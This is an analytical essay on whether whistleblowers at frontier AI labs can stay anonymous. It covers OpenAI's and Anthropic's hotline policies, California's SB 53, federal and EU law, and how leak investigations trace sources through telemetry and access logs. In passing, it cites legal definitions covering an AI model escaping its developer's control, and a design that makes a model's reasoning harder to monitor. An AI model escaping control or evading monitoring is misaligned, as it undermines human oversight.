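The old rule covered every method of identification. It would have forbidden an analyst to search the telemetry for visits to the hotline, a manager to ask around the team, and anyone to compare the report with Slack messages. But it relied on people obeying it, since it set no limits on the logs and named nobody to check how staff used them. The new sentence about metadata doesn't rely on obedience, because OpenAI can't access the metadata, but it protects only that one set of records. OpenAI could have kept the old rule when it added the new sentence, and the two would have worked well together.

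OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for removing the ban. It had no exceptions, so as written it would have stopped the company from tracing a hotline message that threatened violence. OpenAI may also have moved the rule into an internal handbook. Neither the policy nor the page introducing it explains the change, and the published policy omits the revision history listed in its table of contents. Employees therefore can't tell whether OpenAI now permits the searches it had banned or just stopped mentioning them.

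The 2026 policy also places no restriction on using security logs to identify a reporter. OpenAI does promise in it that it "will respect your request for anonymity" when someone raises a safety concern anonymously through the line. A lawyer for an exposed reporter would presumably rely on that sentence, which can fairly be read as ruling out a deliberate attempt to identify the reporter. But the sentence is vaguer than the ban it replaced, and it appears only in the part about safety concerns, so someone who reports fraud can't rely on it.

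Trying to identify a reporter might still count as retaliation. OpenAI defines retaliation as adverse action taken against someone because she used her rights under the policy, or action intended to discourage people from raising concerns. If a manager tried to frighten the team by announcing that security was checking who had visited the hotline, that would seem to meet the definition. A quiet search that led to no action against the reporter would probably not, since the analyst would not have been trying to discourage anybody. The reporter is also unlikely to learn that the search took place. So the definition mainly covers what a company does after it has identified the reporter.

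### When Security receives the report

OpenAI's policy lists Global Security Investigations among the teams that staff can report misconduct to. It also says that one of the company's investigation teams, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security, will lead the inquiry into a credible allegation. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case. Compliance instead reviews AI Safety Concerns with subject-matter experts and can escalate them to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a board committee.

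On paper, then, a safety report goes to people other than those who run the logs. But the line between a safety concern and misconduct is unclear. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an example of a safety concern, but classes *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If the researcher writes that four days of testing was too short, Compliance will probably review her report. If she writes that her manager knew the rules required ten days and stopped the test anyway, she has made the more serious allegation of misconduct, and Security could lead the inquiry, which may bring her report closer to the people best able to identify her.

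If a report alleges that somebody bypassed access controls, the security team may be the only one able to check, and Compliance staff without access to the logs would need its help. But even an honest investigator can discover the reporter by accident, for instance if he pulls the access log for the test spreadsheet to check her dates. Employees can't judge how likely this is, because the policy doesn't specify whether Compliance removes identifying details before it passes a report on.

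In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the revised policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company and found that OpenAI had fully or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. One improvement was the central role of Compliance, since the legal team, whose first duty is to the company, had previously been heavily involved. AIWI also noted that the consent rule on identity applies only in the EU and that OpenAI gives few details about confidentiality elsewhere. Its preliminary assessment doesn't mention the deleted ban, so a reader relying on it would think the written protection of reporters' identities had grown stronger overall, which is doubtful for anonymous reporters in the United States.

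AIWI has become less complimentary since then. In October 2026 its co-leader argued, in a commentary with two co-authors, that OpenAI had policed its safety staff more strongly than its own behaviour (Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). The commentary responded to the dismissal of the three safety researchers, who warned that their firing was having a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies punishing them for speaking out. The dispute doesn't directly concern the Integrity Line, but an employee deciding whether to use it has to guess how the company will behave in situations the policy doesn't cover, and she will probably judge from cases like this one.

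### Anthropic's hotline

Anthropic's policy is narrower. In the December 2025 and February 2026 versions, the company says it "cannot unmask" people who report anonymously through its hotline, and it limits that guarantee to the hotline tool. Stating this limit is more candid than simply promising anonymity. Anthropic makes no such claim about its laptops, network records or message archives.

According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic's reporting tool comes from an outside company, NAVEX, and reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. Security is therefore not the default recipient, but a senior officer close to the research may recognise who wrote a report from the details of the work, without looking at any log.

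The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. AIWI says Anthropic leaves other misconduct and breaches of law to unpublished policies. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, describes three channels for safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and a channel for RSP violations, which is the only anonymous one.

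The scope matters because Anthropic has a second safety framework. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with Californian law, covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation, and the Hub lists neither among the risks for which the RSP currently sets thresholds. An employee who thinks Anthropic has understated a model's hacking ability may therefore have found a breach of the compliance framework but not of the RSP. If so, the anonymous channel as the Hub describes it wouldn't obviously be open to her. One of the unpublished policies may well cover her case, but she would have to know that before choosing where to report.

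Neither the Hub nor AIWI's account mentions a ban on trying to identify a reporter, a limit on searching security logs for one, or a rule that treats such a search as retaliation. Anthropic commits to verifying compliance with its policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews, which AIWI says no other frontier AI company had done publicly. An outside reviewer could in principle check whether anyone had searched for visits to the hotline. When AIWI wrote its account, Anthropic had not said what it measures.

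| | OpenAI, January 2026 | Anthropic, December 2025 and February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous channel | Integrity Line | Hotline run on NAVEX's tool |
| Concerns covered | Misconduct and AI safety | Suspected RSP breaches |
| What the company says it can't do | Access "the metadata" to identify the reporter | "Unmask" anonymous hotline reporters |
| Company's own logs | Not mentioned | Outside the guarantee |
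| Who handles safety reports | Compliance, with experts | Responsible Scaling Officer |

### The other labs

Outsiders know much less about the remaining companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, surveyed labs for its index of AI companies' safety practices and asked which of four statements best described their provisions on anonymity. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the most protective statement, which included anonymous reporting with technical protections, and confidentiality for people who give their names. Google DeepMind said it had technical protections for anonymous reports. xAI said it allowed anonymous reporting but specified no technical measures.

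These answers are weaker evidence than they look because the companies described themselves. The survey also gave "anonymous hotline" as an example of a technical measure, so a lab could claim technical protection just by having one. OpenAI's published policy at the time, the 2024 version, mentions no technical measures except the hotline. The survey didn't cover whether a company could identify hotline users from its own logs.

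Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was public, pointing to Google's code of conduct, and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. The institute concluded in its comparison of the companies that Google DeepMind had no public policy. Both can be right, because a code of conduct can list reporting channels and forbid retaliation without explaining how the company protects a reporter's identity. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, xAI said it kept its policy private because the policy "only applies to xAI employees", which would be true of most whistleblowing policies, including those that companies publish.

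The table is current to January 2026, when AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not published their policies. Neither organisation's comparison includes Microsoft.

| Company | Public | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation | Internal whistleblowing policies; details of the technical protections |
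| Meta | Code of conduct and a link to an integrity hotline | The Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the code refers to |
| Microsoft | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| xAI | A statement that staff can take imminent threats to public safety to government agencies | The policy itself |

Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, did not respond when a journalist asked whether they would publish their policies, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. AIWI's leader also told Transformer that one AI company, which he wouldn't name, had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get such policies published. Prospective employees can't compare an unpublished policy with others, and outsiders can't check whether the company has deleted a sentence from it, whereas they can with OpenAI's. An unpublished policy may still be a good one, and could even contain the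 ban that OpenAI removed.

AIWI advises insiders to consult a lawyer before using any internal channel for a serious concern. It notes that people who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AIWI also says that in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021, the whistleblower had gone to the employer first. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would have faced retaliation at roughly six times the rate of those who didn't. The figures cover different populations, so the true ratio could be quite different. They are also weak evidence about the risk of an anonymous report, because an employer will usually know the name of someone who complained to a manager.

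### What California requires

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which certain employees can disclose information anonymously. The requirement, in subdivision (e) of Labor Code section 1107.1, comes from the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Large developers are those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

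The duty applies when an employee believes in good faith that the developer has violated the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. A separate provision bans retaliation.

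The right belongs to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Narrower eligibility can also weaken anonymity. If a lab with 4,000 staff opened its channel only to 150 covered employees, each report could have come from at most 150 people. AIWI commends OpenAI for not restricting who can use its anonymous channel for these concerns. This wider access lets more people raise concerns and makes it harder to identify a covered employee who reports.

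AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit to several things the Act requires, including the monthly updates and the quarterly sharing. The policy promises an acknowledgement within two business days and, for misconduct reports, ordinarily an update within 30 days. OpenAI may still do the things its policy omits.

The monthly updates create a difficulty that the legislators may not have intended. An anonymous reporter has no inbox to which the company can write, so she has to return to the hotline to read her update, and every return from a company device leaves another trace. Take the hypothetical lab in which 25 of 4,000 staff, including the reporter, visit the hotline site in one month. If 25 people including her visit in the following month too, and the other visitors in the two months are unrelated, the expected number of innocent people who appear in both is

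24 × 24 / 3,999 ≈ 0.14.

She would have about an 87% chance of being the only person on both lists, even before anybody checked which documents she opened. In practice, other people with open reports would also return for updates, which would give her some cover, though not much at a lab that receives few reports. The updates are still worth having, because without them a company could let an anonymous report lapse unnoticed, but they make it more important that the connection is private.

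### Can a traceable process be reasonable?

SB 53 doesn't specify how anonymous the process must be. If a lab buys a hotline that stores no metadata, but the lab's own telemetry records everyone who opens it, there is a serious argument that the lab has complied. The law requires only a reasonable process, and most people would expect an anonymous hotline to be a form that requires no name, on a platform that keeps no identifying data. Employees can also open it on their own phones.

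The lab could add that the same Act requires it to publish how it secures unreleased model weights against theft by insiders as well as outsiders. It could argue that legislators are therefore very unlikely to have meant to outlaw the logs that help prevent insider theft. On this view, the ban on retaliation deals with any remaining risk.

The opposing argument relies on the word "anonymously". If the company that receives a report can identify the reporter with one search, she has something closer to confidentiality, and a weak form of it, since nobody has promised not to look. It doesn't help much that the hotline vendor doesn't know who she is, because the duty is to let employees disclose anonymously *to the developer*, which owns both the report and the telemetry. The ban on retaliation is also a poor substitute for anonymity, since it helps her only after somebody has identified her.

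The second argument seems better on what anonymity means, and the first on what a lab can practically do. They are compatible if whether a precaution is "reasonable" depends partly on how much of a burden it is. Deleting all endpoint telemetry would be a heavy burden, and it's hard to believe the Act requires it. Restoring one sentence that forbids staff to seek out a reporter's identity would be easy, as OpenAI's 2024 policy shows, and so would adding a notice to the hotline page warning people not to use a company laptop. A lab that keeps the logs and takes neither step would struggle to explain why its process is reasonable, though a court might still accept it.

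The warning would be of limited help. An employee can describe a shortened safety test from her own phone, but to attach the spreadsheet that proves it, she first has to get the file off the company's systems. OpenAI's policy lists taking documents outside those systems as theft, "unless protected by law".

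## When a disclosure is protected and when it is a leak

OpenAI makes an exception for documents that the law protects, but the researcher has to work out which documents those are, and she can't tell from the documents alone. Sending a two-page memo about the shortened safety test to California's Attorney General may be a protected disclosure, while sending the same memo to a newspaper is probably a leak. The recipient often determines whether the disclosure is protected, but it also depends on what the memo reveals and what she had reason to believe when she sent it.

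### Recipient, content and belief

Five sets of rules matter most to staff at an AI lab. Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, part of SB 53, protects whistleblowers and requires an anonymous channel. Section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, applies in every industry. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets companies sue over stolen secrets but gives some whistleblowers immunity. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 covers people who contact the agency's staff. The EU Whistleblower Directive sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law.

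| Law | Who may receive the information | What it must concern | What the person must believe or intend |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, section 1107.1(a) | The Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | Reasonable cause to believe that the information shows this |
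| Labor Code section 1102.5 | A government or law enforcement agency, a public body holding an inquiry, someone with authority over the employee, or an employee with power to investigate or correct the problem | A violation of a law or regulation | Reasonable cause to believe that the information shows this |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity | A government official or an attorney, in confidence, or a court, under seal | A suspected violation of law, for disclosures to officials and attorneys | For those disclosures, reporting or investigating the violation must be the sole purpose |
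| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | A possible violation of securities law | No separate test |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | The employer, a public authority or, under extra conditions, the public | A breach of EU law in the fields that the Directive lists | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true |

None of the four American provisions lists journalists as recipients of protected disclosures. SB 53 protects disclosures to only some colleagues. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a colleague without authority over the whistleblower must be a "covered employee" who can investigate, discover or correct the problem.

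It is unclear who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), points out that a broad reading would include anyone working on information security, because the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. On that reading, a researcher who tells a security analyst about a catastrophic danger could be making a protected disclosure, and the analyst could make one too. On a narrow reading, the term might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

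The content test is a problem for AI staff because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken a law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining about this gap and broad confidentiality agreements (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

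SB 53 partly closes the gap, but its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, and that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not either.

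The researcher may have an easier route to protection. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework promised ten days of testing and the company stopped after four, her memo would show a violation of law, and section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported it to the right recipient. If the framework didn't specify a number of days, she would probably have to show a catastrophic danger. She might be able to do so if the test measured whether the model helps with biological weapons, but would be unlikely to if it measured whether the model gives bad tax advice.

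Neither Californian section requires her to be right. Reasonable cause means that someone in her position, with the information she had, could sensibly have reached the same view. LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers, though it worries that people will be put off by having to judge whether an unfamiliar risk crosses such a high threshold.

Section 1102.5 has an exception for action against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and a lab may claim that almost any technical memo contains some. Section 1107.1 has no such exception. The Defend Trade Secrets Act provides immunity under federal and state trade-secret law, but a report to an official qualifies only if it concerns a *suspected violation of law*. A covered employee who warns the Attorney General about a catastrophic danger that isn't illegal may therefore keep her protection against dismissal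 under SB 53 and still face a trade-secret claim. Suing her would be risky for the company, but she can't know in advance that it won't.

### Proving why the company acted

A lab that dismisses an employee who made a report will rarely give the report as the reason. Subdivision (g) of section 1107.1 therefore divides the burden of proof. The employee must first show that her protected disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

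SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the employer only if the disclosure qualifies for protection. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her objections would have qualified only if they concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act, and concerns about child safety may involve neither.

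An employee would also normally need evidence that whoever dismissed her knew or suspected that she had made the disclosure. This gives a lab a selfish reason to avoid finding out who made it. The lab has a good defence if nobody involved in the dismissal knew who wrote the report, but if its security team ran a search and circulated her name, she can use the search as evidence.

### What Congress and New York have done

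The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection across the country, but Congress hasn't passed it. Senator Chuck Grassley and his co-sponsors introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health and labor committee, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it isn't enacted before the new Congress sits in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

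The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report violations of federal law, or substantial and specific dangers to public safety, health or national security, to managers, regulators, the Attorney General or any member of Congress. It would also stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, gives the alleged use of such restrictive agreements as a reason for the bill.

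Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis published by AIWI, but criticise one phrase in it. To be protected for reporting a danger, a whistleblower would have to show that the company had failed to "appropriately respond". The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could point to almost anything it had done. If the researcher's lab held one meeting about the shortened test and carried on, its lawyers would presumably argue that the meeting was an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. Without that change, the federal provision on legal violations wouldn't protect someone who reported only a breach of SB 53.

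New York's frontier AI safety law, the RAISE Act, contains no whistleblower protections of its own, and the law firm Davis Polk lists their absence among its main differences from California's law. The governor signed amendments to the Act on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Accounts differ on when legislators removed the protections. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a section on employees and contractors in the original law that the amended one lacks, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the removal to an earlier amendment of the bill.

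The omission is less serious because New York's general whistleblower law is in some ways broader than California's. LawAI notes that the New York law extends to contractors and covers dangers to public health and safety, including significant harm to one person, even where nobody has broken a law.

Congress might also displace California's rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to information from a sponsor's office reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November that sponsor was reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws. It is unclear how either version would affect SB 53's whistleblower section.

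### The weights, the memo and the newspaper

Selling model weights to a rival is clearly a leak. The rival isn't on any list of recipients for protected disclosures, and the weights don't reveal wrongdoing. A sincere belief that the rival would handle the model more safely wouldn't protect the seller. If he had filed an honest hotline report the week before, that report would still be protected, but the lab could dismiss him for the sale and would have little trouble proving that its reason was independent of the report.

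The Attorney General is on California's lists of recipients, so the researcher is protected in sending the safety memo there if she has reasonable cause and the memo contains the kind of information the law covers. If the memo shows a suspected violation and she sends it in confidence, solely to report that violation, federal law also gives her immunity from trade-secret claims. She could show it to her own lawyer on the same terms.

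How she obtained the memo still matters, since the federal immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access to material. A memo she wrote, or could open in the ordinary course of her job, is very different from one she got with a colleague's password. The amount she takes matters too, because American courts have often been unsympathetic to employees who took far more than their report needed. Sending two pages is much safer than sending the whole project folder.

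If the researcher works in San Francisco and sends those two pages to a journalist, she loses nearly all of this protection. None of the California or federal provisions in the table covers the disclosure, and the pending federal bill wouldn't either. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

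An employee in Dublin would have a better chance of being protected if she went public, which the American provisions don't cover at all. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act, so it would apply if the shortened test breached that Act. The Directive protects public disclosure mostly as a last resort. She could go public if she had first reported to a public authority and it had taken no appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months. She could also go public immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or have little prospect of success.

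A data-loss alert about the copied memo can't tell an analyst whether it will end up with the Attorney General or with a newspaper.

### Whom Anthropic's staff may tell

AI researchers often want to discuss a worry with an expert outside the company. Suppose an engineer thinks an unusual design feature makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor, so he describes it to a safety researcher at a nonprofit. If the company hasn't authorised the conversation, this is a leak, even if his motive is sensible. SB 53 doesn't protect the disclosure because the safety researcher isn't a public official, the engineer's manager or a covered employee.

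The company can change that by authorising the recipient. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* also describes staff as free to share almost everything outside the excluded categories.

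If the engineer worked at Anthropic, he could therefore tell a METR evaluator, as part of his job, that a safety test had ended early. Telling the evaluator about the design feature might still be a leak, because the feature could count as model architecture. He would have to describe the danger without revealing the design that causes it, which will sometimes be impossible. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

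The agreement also lets concerns reach the public lawfully. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without facing a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld material. This helps an employee whose alternative was going to a journalist. Such access depends on the company, though. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on a lower tier, does narrower investigations and needs approval to publish.

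Permission to talk to METR is also weaker than legal protection. If Anthropic dismissed the engineer for a conversation it had encouraged, he could show that he hadn't leaked anything, but METR isn't among the recipients SB 53 lists. LawAI says the Act doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation either, and Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill wouldn't cover evaluators at independent organisations, because the lab doesn't employ them.

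Authorisation doesn't make a conversation private either. METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware, so a message to one of them over the company's systems would presumably leave the same records as a message to a colleague. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, but Reuters did not report any such interviews among the terms.

### When an anonymous report appears in the press

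In the hardest case, the researcher follows the correct procedure. She describes the shortened test through the anonymous channel in April, and in June a newspaper prints three sentences from her report. Someone has leaked it, and investigators would naturally try to identify her.

Several other people may have had the text, however, including Compliance staff, the experts they consulted, and the officers and directors who receive such reports each quarter. Suppose 15 people other than the author saw the report, exactly one of the 16 gave it to the newspaper, and investigators think the author is three times as likely to have done so as any of the others. The chance that she is the leaker is

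3 / (3 + 15) ≈ 17%.

On those invented numbers, an investigation that starts by identifying the author has about a five-in-six chance of exposing somebody who leaked nothing. Investigators could instead start by checking the 15 known readers, which they can do without anyone learning who wrote the report. If that fails, they would face a harder choice.

If she did speak to the newspaper, she has made two disclosures. Her internal report may well be protected, but her disclosure to the press probably isn't. The company could discipline her for speaking to the press, but under subdivision (g) it might have to prove that it would have treated any other leaker the same way. That would be harder to prove if the company had ignored several leaks of flattering news.

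### Who mishandled the information

OpenAI's explanation that it dismissed three safety researchers over sensitive information belongs to a more general defence of leak investigations. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A leak investigation asks who passed company information to someone not authorised to have it.
2. Investigators can answer that question without asking whether anybody raised a safety concern.
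3. An investigation that doesn't ask about safety concerns doesn't target the people who raise them.
4. So leak investigations don't target whistleblowers.

The first step may be true of a particular investigation, but that depends on how the lab chooses its cases. If a lab investigates a leak about a skipped test but ignores one about an impressive new model, it is choosing cases by how much they embarrass it. Outsiders could check this if labs published how many leaks they investigate and what each leak was about.

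The second step holds for stolen weights, because someone copied a very large file and investigators may be able to identify them from the logs without using the hotline. The step is much weaker when the leaked material is itself a safety concern. Investigators then look for people who knew about the problem, had the document and seemed unhappy, which describes the person who reported the concern as well as the leaker. In the June newspaper case, investigators can't find out whether the author was the leaker without learning who the author is.

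Investigators also can't exclude protected whistleblowers at the start. Whether a disclosure is protected can depend on what the person believed and whom else she told, and investigators usually learn this only after identifying her. For example, a memo that turned up outside the company may have gone to the Attorney General first. By the time a lawyer concludes that the law protected the sender, the security team already knows who she is.

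The third step relies on an ambiguity in "target", which could mean trying to catch whistleblowers or being likely to identify them, among others. The argument may well be right that investigators aren't trying to catch whistleblowers, and many probably have no interest in safety complaints. But it doesn't show that their investigations are unlikely to identify whistleblowers.

The employer can fairly reply that no law obliges it to ignore theft. Even under SB 53, a temporary court order protecting an employee doesn't stop the company from disciplining her for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. If filing a hotline report gave employees immunity from investigation, anyone planning to steal model weights could file one first. Labs can't run security under such a rule, and nobody should expect a court to impose it.

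This reply justifies finding out who copied a file and where the copy went, but it doesn't justify searching the telemetry for hotline visitors just because a newspaper has printed something embarrassing, at least when the company has no sign that the leaker used the hotline. The two inquiries use the same records but differ in what an analyst searches for and why.

### Laws against looking

Most of these laws apply after the employer has identified the reporter. Section 1107.1 forbids retaliation, and rules or contracts that prevent protected disclosures, but it does not expressly ban attempts to identify an anonymous reporter. A lawyer could argue that a deliberate search defeats the duty to provide an anonymous process or amounts to a policy of preventing reports. When deciding whether to grant temporary relief under the section, courts must also consider the chilling effect on other covered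 employees. Temporary relief is an uncomfortable remedy because the reporter would have to go to court, perhaps under a pseudonym, to stop the company from learning her name.

LawAI identifies a more basic weakness in that a covered employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but is protected from retaliation only if she had *reasonable cause* for her belief. Suppose the researcher honestly misread a chart that most people in her job would have read correctly. She was entitled to use the channel, but if the company then identifies and dismisses her, she may have no retaliation claim under section 1107.1. Anonymity was her main protection, and the statute provides no clear remedy for losing it.

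Section 1102.5 also requires reasonable cause, so it doesn't solve her problem. It helps some people whom a search wrongly identifies, because it forbids retaliation based on the employer's belief that an employee has disclosed or may disclose a violation. Section 1107.1(a) refers only to retaliation for disclosing. So if the report concerned a catastrophic danger but no violation of law, an innocent colleague who was among the suspects and lost her job over it would have less explicit protection than the reporter. A court might well read Section 1107.1(a) more broadly.

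Fines alone are unlikely to deter a large lab from violating either section. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, although an employee who sues can also win damages.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act limits liability for a disclosure but doesn't regulate a company's search for the person who made it. Rule 21F-17 goes further by forbidding *any action* to impede someone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. In January 2017 the SEC announced a settlement with HomeStreet, a Seattle bank holding company. According to the SEC, the company had assumed a whistleblower was behind a request for documents and had tried to find out who it was. HomeStreet paid $500,000 without admitting or denying the charges.

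Of these American examples, the HomeStreet case is the closest to a penalty for trying to identify a whistleblower. But the SEC also accused the company of accounting failures, of suggesting to a suspected whistleblower that it might not pay his legal costs, and of using severance agreements that discouraged reports, so the case doesn't establish that a silent search of logs would break Rule 21F-17. The rule would also cover the researcher only if she told the SEC about something like a misleading statement to investors. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include a ban on impeding or discouraging protected activity, modeled on the rule. The bill's current list of prohibited acts, which runs from dismissal to harassment, doesn't mention attempts to identify someone.

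The EU Directive deals with identity more directly, and OpenAI's promise to reporters in the EU closely follows it. Unless the law requires disclosure, authorised staff need the reporter's explicit consent to pass on her name or anything from which her identity may be "directly or indirectly deduced". This seems to cover the identifying details in a safety report. If a compliance officer in Dublin sends a security analyst the full text, including a run number that only three people knew, he may have breached the rule even if he never mentions a name. Member states must penalise both such breaches and attempts to hinder reporting.

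Like OpenAI's promise, though, the Directive doesn't expressly forbid trying to deduce who the whistleblower is. An analyst who compares hotline visits with his own telemetry has received nothing from the authorised staff. His legal position would be much weaker once he passed the name to a manager, and a national court might find that the search itself hindered reporting. Under the Directive, someone who reports anonymously and is later identified also keeps her protection against retaliation if she had reasonable grounds for her belief.

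Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act forbids public authorities, with some exceptions, from investigating who gave information to the press for publication. The ban wouldn't bind an ordinary private AI lab, which isn't a public authority. For an employee in San Francisco, the sentence that OpenAI removed from its policy in 2026 prohibited searching for the person who made a report more clearly than anything in SB 53 does.

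## How AI labs have investigated leaks

American law does little to stop labs from trying to identify whistleblowers, so whistleblowers' anonymity depends a lot on what labs choose to do. Most of the public evidence comes from leak investigations at OpenAI, which dismissed two researchers after one in 2024 and three more after another in October 2026. As far as outsiders know, none of the five had used an anonymous channel, so we can't tell from these cases whether OpenAI has ever tried to identify someone who did. The cases do show what its investigators looked at and what sort of conduct the company dismissed people for.

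### From an article to a name

Investigators looking for the source of a press story often have little evidence besides the story. Suppose a newspaper reports that a lab's next model will do less of its reasoning in writing, and gives the project's code name and the 11-week length of a training run. Investigators would pick out the facts only insiders could have known, then search the company's files and messages for them. They might find all of them in one design document and in a Slack channel where engineers discussed it.

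Investigators then list everyone who had access to the document or channel. At a lab with an open research culture, this list can be very long. An OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, according to a person cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, so OpenAI's lists are probably getting shorter.

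The access log shows who opened the document, usually far fewer people than had access to it, though the source may instead have heard the facts in a meeting. Mistakes in the article can also help identify the source. If the article reports that a 12-week training run took 11 weeks, and only an early draft of the document contained that error, the source probably saw that draft or spoke to someone who had. Some companies prepare for leaks by giving people copies with slightly different wording, so that investigators can trace a quoted sentence to one copy.

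Investigators may also ask who had a motive. Someone who argued against the design on Slack will look more suspicious than someone who never mentioned it.

Interviews usually follow. An interview can clear someone, for instance if she was on leave when the draft circulated. It can also get her into new trouble, because a company may treat a forgotten detail as a lie.

Investigators may then want to see devices. A lab can usually search its own laptops without asking, but it has to ask for an employee's personal phone. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to request access to employees' personal social media, which it defines to include text messages, but it makes an exception for material they reasonably believe to be relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employee can refuse to unlock her phone, but she may expect the refusal to count against her.

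Finally, the lab decides on discipline, which requires much less proof than a criminal conviction. Most employment in California is at will, so an employer can dismiss someone without showing wrongdoing, as long as its reason isn't unlawful. A lab can therefore dismiss people it distrusts even if it never identifies the leaker.

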